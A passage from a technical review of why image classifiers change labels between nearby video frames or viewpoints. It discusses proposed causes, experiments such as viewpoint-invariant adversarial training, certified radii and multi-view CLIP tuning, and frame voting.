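Near-copies of test frames in the training data can't explain the failures in the large video studies, because most of the classifiers were trained on ImageNet, not on the test videos. A careful split doesn't guarantee stable predictions either, since a classifier can have high per-frame accuracy and still fail on a nearby frame for almost every object. A frame-level split makes these failures harder to notice because it raises accuracy on both the anchor frame and its neighbours.

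### Which explanations can hold together

Sampling, a misplaced boundary and sparse training data can all contribute to the same failure. If aliasing causes a small shift to change a network's features slightly, the label changes only if the image was already close to a learned boundary, and that boundary is most likely to be misplaced where training examples are scarce. This would explain why Azulay and Weiss found that one-pixel shifts hardly ever change the labels of typical images. Test images that are near-copies of training images would then hide the problem from the reported accuracy. Spikes and a misplaced boundary are competing explanations for any one error, although a network could have errors of both kinds.

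An experiment with rendered objects could separate the causes. Researchers would train an ordinary network and an alias-free version of it, each once on a varied set of viewpoints and once on a narrow set with the same number of images. They would then test all four trained networks on new objects. Around each correctly classified view, they would render a grid of camera positions extending 5 degrees either way, horizontally and vertically, in quarter-degree steps, for a total of 1,681 views (41 × 41). Using 300 starting views would require about 504,000 images, close to the number Madan and colleagues rendered for training. A second grid, in which the camera turns but stays in place, would isolate the effect of image shifts.

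| Cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Sampling | The alias-free network has far fewer failures, especially when the camera only turns |
| Spikes | Failing views form small islands surrounded by correct ones |
| Misplaced boundary | Failing views form broad connected areas, and the correct class's score falls gradually towards them |
| Thin coverage | Failures are rarer after varied training and more frequent far from the training views |

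In a transformer with 16-pixel patches, sampling should also produce a repeating pattern of failures. For a 224-pixel picture with a 60-degree field of view, turning the camera by about 4.7 degrees moves the centre of the picture by one patch. Failures that recur at roughly this interval would suggest that the patch grid causes them.

Researchers could measure the effect of near-copies by retraining the same networks with some views of the test objects added to the training data. If accuracy rose on those objects but not on others left out of training, the gain would come from memorizing specific objects. No published study appears to combine these comparisons, so the relative importance of the causes of failure in ordinary video remains unknown.

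## Experiments on reducing the failures

Researchers have tried to make classifiers more stable by changing how networks train, adding training images, and searching for views that cause failures and training on them. Many of these changes raise per-frame accuracy, and worst-frame accuracy usually rises with it. But a change improves stability only if it also shrinks the gap between the two, or at least raises the share of per-frame accuracy that the classifier keeps on the worst frames.

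### Regularisation, distorted pictures and adversarial training

Gu and colleagues tried several regularisation techniques, which discourage a network from fitting its training images too closely, on their twelve architectures. Weight decay penalises large weights, and label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than certain. Other techniques limit the numbers that enter softmax, or replace softmax with a separate yes-or-no score for each class. They also tried adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar outputs for an image and an adversarially perturbed copy of it.

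None of the six techniques raised conditional accuracy for all twelve architectures, although the team tried 25 settings of each. The best gains were 1.3 points for VGG19 with logit squeezing, 1.2 for ResNet-152 with weight decay and 0.8 for MobileNet with adversarial logit pairing. A gain of 1 point would be useful, since the best classifiers lost only about 3 points. But these are the best results from 72 combinations of technique and architecture, so a few gains of this size could be luck.

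Shankar and colleagues tested networks that other researchers had trained to withstand distortions. "Kept" in the table is worst-frame accuracy divided by anchor-frame accuracy.

| Network and training | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Drop | Kept | YTBB-Robust | Drop | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 67.5 → 52.5 | 15.0 | 78% | 57.0 → 43.8 | 13.2 | 77% |
| ResNet-50, with JPEG-compressed pictures | 68.8 → 53.2 | 15.6 | 77% | 62.3 → 45.7 | 16.6 | 73% |
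| ResNeXt-101, adversarial training | 54.3 → 40.8 | 13.5 | 75% | 53.6 → 43.2 | 10.4 | 81% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on video frames | 80.8 → 65.7 | 15.1 | 81% | 91.4 → 82.0 | 9.4 | 90% |

Shankar and colleagues report median accuracy drops of 15.6 and 16.6 points for noise augmentation, which adds distorted copies of pictures to the training set. Both medians equal the drops of the network trained on JPEG-compressed pictures. On YTBB-Robust, the three networks trained on noise rather than compression lost slightly less, between 14.5 and 15.1 points, but still more than the ordinary ResNet-50. JPEG training raised accuracy on the YouTube anchor frames by 5 points but worst-frame accuracy by only 2.

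Adversarial training made the drops smaller but greatly reduced accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. (The main results give the adversarially trained network's drop there as 12.4, but its anchor-frame and worst-frame accuracies differ by 13.5.) An ordinary ResNeXt-101 scored 73.3% on the anchor frames and 57.2% on the worst frames, about 19 and 16 points higher than the adversarially trained network. On YTBB-Robust, the adversarially trained network kept a larger share of its accuracy than the ResNet-50, but its worst-frame accuracy was no higher.

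### Fine-tuning on video frames

Fine-tuning on video raised accuracy far more than any of these methods. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, ResNet-50 gained 13 points on both anchor and worst frames, so the drop between them hardly changed. On YTBB-Robust, it gained 34 points on anchor frames and 38 on worst frames, and the drop fell from 13.2 to 9.4 points.

The YouTube network's drop shrank even though it was trained without neighbouring frames. Shankar and colleagues trained it only on Gu and colleagues' anchor frames, one from each shot. For ImageNet-Vid, they trained on every frame of 4,000 videos, about 1.2 million frames in all, and that network's drop did not shrink. Variety among the shots may matter more than extra frames from each. Some of the YouTube network's gain probably has nothing to do with stability, because the network also learned the test's own class list, which ImageNet's classes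 match poorly.

The benefit also varied between architectures. After fine-tuning, Inception-ResNet-v2 reached 91.3% on the YouTube anchor frames, about the same as ResNet-50, but its drop was still 12.3 points. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, training ResNet-50 as an object detector, with boxes as well as labels, gave a drop of about 12 points instead of 15, an improvement within the margin of error.

### Training on more camera positions

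The 2019 drone study tested whether training on pictures from more positions reduces failures. Its researchers set aside four objects per class for testing and trained on the other sixteen. They compared three training sets: ImageNet pictures of the 23 classes, drone pictures taken only from the front, and drone pictures from all eight positions. They also combined each training set with eight defences. Five altered the training pictures, for example by rotating them, blurring them or changing their colours, and three were forms of adversarial training.

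The table shows recognition rates in per cent, averaged over the three networks. The last two columns average the defences of each kind.

| Training pictures | After camera shake, no defence | After a change of position, no defence | Change of position, altered pictures | Change of position, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.7 | 47.2 | 46.1 | 47.5 |
| Drone, front views | 82.0 | 63.7 | 61.5 | 58.2 |
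| Drone, all eight positions | 87.1 | 79.1 | 77.3 | 72.3 |

Half of the 32-point gain after a change of position came from front views alone. These contain no new angles, so they most likely helped by making the networks familiar with the drone's camera and the green screens. Adding the other seven positions brought another 15 points. It also narrowed the gap between shake and a change of position from 18 points to 8, which is better evidence that the networks became less dependent on angle. However, the full set is eight times as large as the set of front views, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of new angles from that of additional pictures.

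The defences were much less useful. Once the networks had trained on drone pictures, adversarial training lowered their recognition of objects from other positions by 5 to 7 points on average. The researchers suggest that adversarial perturbations mostly create unnatural pictures, which no longer help when real ones are available. After training on front views, colour changes were the best defence against shake, raising recognition from 82.0% to 86.4%.

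In the harder test, which uses the most misleading of five pictures, accuracy can rise without the drop shrinking, so the two need separate treatment. After training on front views, recognition accuracy under a change of position was 63.7% for a random picture and 49.3% for the most misleading one. Both figures were 16 points higher than with ImageNet training, so the drop between them was still about 14 points. For camera shake, the drop shrank from 22 points to 16.

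### Retraining on failures found by a search

Developers can add failing views found by a search to the training set, with their correct labels. When Madan and colleagues did this with their artificial data, the attack rate stayed at 100%. They had expected this because the failures come from the same range as the ordinary training data. Adding them only made the training set 20% larger, and these networks needed far more data than that to become robust.

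The experiment is a weak test of the general idea of retraining on failures. Madan and colleagues report only one round of retraining, whereas adversarial training normally repeats the search for failures as the network changes, so that the training examples reflect its current weaknesses. They also don't report retraining on failures involving their rendered objects.

On those rendered objects, a ResNet18 that started from pretrained weights had an attack rate of 58%, against 71% for one trained from scratch, although their accuracies were similar (76% and 75%). With about 200 starting images for each network, the 13-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the search, but it could still be a peculiarity of the two trained networks. The result fits Madan and colleagues' suggestion that better starting weights could make networks more robust.

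### Viewpoint-invariant adversarial training

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, repeat the search throughout training. Their method, viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), begins by building a neural radiance field for each training object. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. The inner search looks for camera positions from which the current network does badly.
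2. The outer step renders pictures from those positions, mixes them with ordinary photographs and adjusts the network's weights to classify both correctly.

For an object $i$ with the correct label $y_i$, let $R_i(v)$ be its rendering from viewpoint $v$, let $L$ be the classification error that training tries to reduce, and let $W$ be the network's weights. The whole procedure aims at

$$\min_W \sum_i \max_{p_i}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_i}\,L\big(f_W(R_i(v)),y_i\big)+\lambda H(p_i)\Big]$$

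The search chooses a distribution $p_i$ of viewpoints rather than a single viewpoint. The term $H(p_i)$ measures how spread out the distribution is, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term, so the search can't return just one bad angle. ViewFool used a distribution with a single peak. VIAT uses a mixture with 15 peaks, because an object can have several separate regions of failing views, and a network trained on only one of them may still misclassify views from the others.

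Searching for failing viewpoints would normally be too slow to repeat during training. Faster radiance fields and the new search method cut the time per object from eight hours to three minutes. After the first round, VIAT updates the viewpoints of only some objects in each pass through the data. It also reuses failing viewpoints across objects of the same class, since a view that hides one sofa's shape usually hides another's.

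Ruan and colleagues trained classifiers on IM3D, a new collection of 1,000 virtual objects in 100 ImageNet classes, and reserved a tenth of the objects for validation. The table shows accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on viewpoints that the search found to cause errors.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, failing views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, failing views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
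| Photographs only | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| With renderings from common angles | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| With renderings from random angles | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| VIAT | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

VIAT greatly improved accuracy on failing views and barely reduced it on photographs. Training on random angles, which requires no search, produced about half of the gain for ResNet-50 and 70% of it for ViT-B/16. Searching for failing views produced the rest, but the test views come from the same kind of search, which favours VIAT.

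VIAT's gains on real photographs were mostly small. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.7 points on the drone pictures, 1.4 on CO3D and 1.5 on ObjectNet. The gain was larger on MIRO, a collection of 120 objects photographed from all around, including from above and below, where accuracy rose from 57.4% to 65.9%. VIAT's renderings cover a similarly wide range of angles. In the drone study, training on real drone pictures raised accuracy after a change of position by 32 points, although that study used older networks and a test that suited the training pictures.

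The same team published ImageNet-V+, a test set of about 100,000 failing views. The best of 40 ordinary classifiers scored 29.4% on it, and BLIP-2, a vision-language model from 2023, scored 57.9%. VIAT raised the score of Swin-B from 24.0% to 79.3% and that of ResNet-50 from 15.7% to 31.3%. These gains overstate what VIAT would do for new objects, because ImageNet-V+ shows the same 1,000 objects as IM3D, and VIAT trains on nine tenths of them. Like the scores on ImageNet-V, the scores on ImageNet-V+ do not directly measure robustness across nearby frames.

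### What a certified radius covers

Ruan and colleagues also developed a certificate of viewpoint robustness, called ViewRS. It applies to a smoothed classifier, which classifies many renderings from viewpoints scattered around the chosen one and returns the most common label. If the correct label wins a share $p_A$ of these votes and the scatter has standard deviation $\sigma$, the smoothed classifier's label can't change within a radius of

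$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma=0.1$, as in the experiments, a share of 85% gives a radius of about 0.10, and 93% gives about 0.15.

In these units, a radius of 0.1 allows the camera to move 18 degrees around the object, move 7 degrees up or down, or tilt 3 degrees, if nothing else changes. When all six camera parameters change in proportion, the limits shrink to about 7, 3 and 1 degrees. VIAT increased the average radius from 0.105 to 0.150 for ResNet-50 and from 0.167 to 0.201 for ViT-B/16. The share of objects that the smoothed classifiers certifiably classified correctly rose from 41% to 77% for ResNet-50 and from 78% to 94% for ViT-B/16.

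These radii are far larger than the fractions of a thousandth of a degree in formal verification, but they guarantee something much weaker. At a radius of 0.105, the underlying network may still misclassify about 15% of the scattered views, because the correctly classified views outvote them. Any of those misclassified views could be the next frame from a moving camera. The certificate also depends on random sampling. Ruan and colleagues used 1,000 renderings per object and accepted a 0.1% risk that a certificate is wrong. Under those settings, even if all 1,000 renderings receive the same label, the certificate can establish only that at least 99.3% of all scattered views would receive it, so no radius could exceed about 0.25.

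The smoothed classifier is also hard to use with real cameras because it needs renderings from around the current viewpoint, which require a 3D model of the object. The guarantee covers renderings from a radiance field, starting from one typical view of each object, but not photographs with other backgrounds, blur or lighting.

### Fine-tuning CLIP on many views

VIAT takes a lot of compute for large models. Training ResNet-50 on about 1,000 objects took around 400 GPU-hours. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) therefore adapted the idea to CLIP and similar models without using radiance fields, in *Omniview-Tuning*. They collected 4.6 million images of about 95,000 objects, including both renderings and frames from MVImgNet, and used another model to write the captions. That model tended to identify the same object as different things in different views, so the team gave it the correct class.

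Omniview-Tuning leaves most of the model's weights unchanged and trains a few million additional ones. It trains the model to match pictures to captions and to produce similar features for different views of an object. Before each pass through the data, it calculates a central feature vector for every object and picks the five views farthest from it. Training then moves those five towards the centre. The team avoided aligning every view because they expected that to damage what the model had already learned.

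The table shows accuracy before and after tuning for three models. OOD-CV-Pose contains photographs of objects in unusual poses, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other depictions.

| Test set | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V+ | 37.1 → 59.5 | 53.2 → 69.8 | 66.4 → 75.4 |
| MIRO | 33.0 → 35.4 | 42.3 → 50.0 | 48.1 → 46.4 |
| OOD-CV-Pose | 46.9 → 52.8 | 52.4 → 57.3 | 58.9 → 57.0 |
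| ImageNet | 66.5 → 67.8 | 75.2 → 77.3 | 79.1 → 77.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 61.0 → 50.3 | 74.5 → 71.3 | 81.8 → 77.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8 → 65.0 | 83.7 → 79.2 | 84.1 → 84.0 |

The largest gains are on ImageNet-V+, whose objects come from IM3D, which is also part of the training data. Gains on photographs are smaller, and the strongest starting model got slightly worse on MIRO and OOD-CV-Pose. The smallest model lost more than 10 points on ImageNet-R and CIFAR-100. Using the tuned CLIP in the vision-language model LLaVA-7B raised the share of captions that named the right object from 20.4% to 26.4% on ImageNet-V+, but only from 46.4% to 46.5% on OOD-CV-Pose.

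Most of the gain in accuracy on viewpoint tests comes from having many views and aligning them. For OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, average accuracy on four such tests rose from 53.4% to 57.5% after tuning with captions and the added weights, and to 62.3% when view alignment was included. Picking the most extreme views mattered much less. For ViT-B/32, replacing them with random views lowered the average only from 52.6% to 51.5%.

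### Consistent features in newer models

More recent work also tries to make features agree across views, but evaluates them on tasks other than classification. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) adds small trainable parts to DINOv2 so it can process several views together. In its experiments, this cut the error in locating the same point of an object in another view from 0.103 to 0.025. Features were most consistent across views when training omitted the penalty that keeps them close to the original ones, but they then drifted away from what DINOv2 had learned about the meaning of the picture.

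*DINOcular* (2026) found a similar conflict. Fine-tuning only for agreement between views made segmentation collapse, and two of the training objectives even made it harder to match points between views. A contrastive objective, which pulls matching points together and pushes others apart, improved the matching. Combining it with the model's original training objective also restored segmentation. Neither project tested classification, but the results matter for it because consistent features are useless to a classifier if they no longer distinguish a fox from a sheep.

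Smoother features don't guarantee a constant label either. *Learning Time in Static Classifiers* (2025) proves that if the features of consecutive frames differ by at most $\epsilon$, the class scores differ by at most $L\epsilon$, where $L$ depends on the size of the last layer's weights. This prevents sudden jumps in the scores, but the label can still change when two classes are nearly tied.

### Averaging and voting over frames

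A system can also leave the classifier alone and combine its answers for the last $m$ frames. Voting returns the most common label. Averaging adds up the scores and returns the class with the highest average:

$$\bar p_t(c)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}p_{t-j}(c)$$

Voting across frames and averaging their scores can give different labels. Suppose "fox" scores 0.45, 0.48 and 0.95 in three frames, and "sheep" scores 0.50, 0.49 and 0.03. Voting returns "sheep" by two to one, while averaging returns "fox", at 0.63 against 0.34. Averaging makes better use of near-ties, but one wrong prediction with a high score can outweigh two correct predictions with narrow margins.

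How much either method helps depends on whether errors in neighbouring frames occur together. A hypothetical classifier that mislabels 10% of frames could make its errors independently, or it could mislabel 5% of objects in every frame, with its remaining errors scattered at random over the other objects. Both cases assume that all wrong answers for an object agree, which is the worst case for voting. The last column gives the delay, at 30 frames per second, before a newly visible object can win the vote if every earlier frame in the window showed something else.

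| Frames in the vote | Error, independent | Error, half of it persistent | Delay after the first frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.03 s |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% | 0.07 s |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 0.13 s |

Using nine frames nearly eliminates mistakes if errors are independent. If errors persist across frames, the error rate can't fall below 5%, and three frames achieve most of the possible gain. The persistent case is more realistic because errors in ordinary videos are strongly clustered.

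Correcting failures that last for several frames requires longer voting windows. If the label is wrong for ten frames in a row, only a vote over at least 21 frames is guaranteed to override it. With a window that long, ten frames must pass before a new object's label can win the vote. At 30 frames per second that takes a third of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 metres. A system that labels a photo archive can wait that long, or use later frames as well as earlier ones, but an emergency braking system can't do either.

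Views from positions farther apart should be more useful than consecutive frames because they are less likely to share an error. Moving the camera also takes time, but it is the only option when the viewpoint is accidental.

A robot could save time by moving only when the current view looks unreliable. The detectors that Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained to recognise unstable views from the features of a single picture might serve this purpose, though they would raise many false alarms. The detector for CLIP was right for 88.5% of product views. If it is equally accurate on stable and unstable views, and 3% of views are unstable, about four out of five alarms would be false. An unnecessary look from another angle would delay a household robot only briefly, but a vehicle in traffic may not be able to take one.
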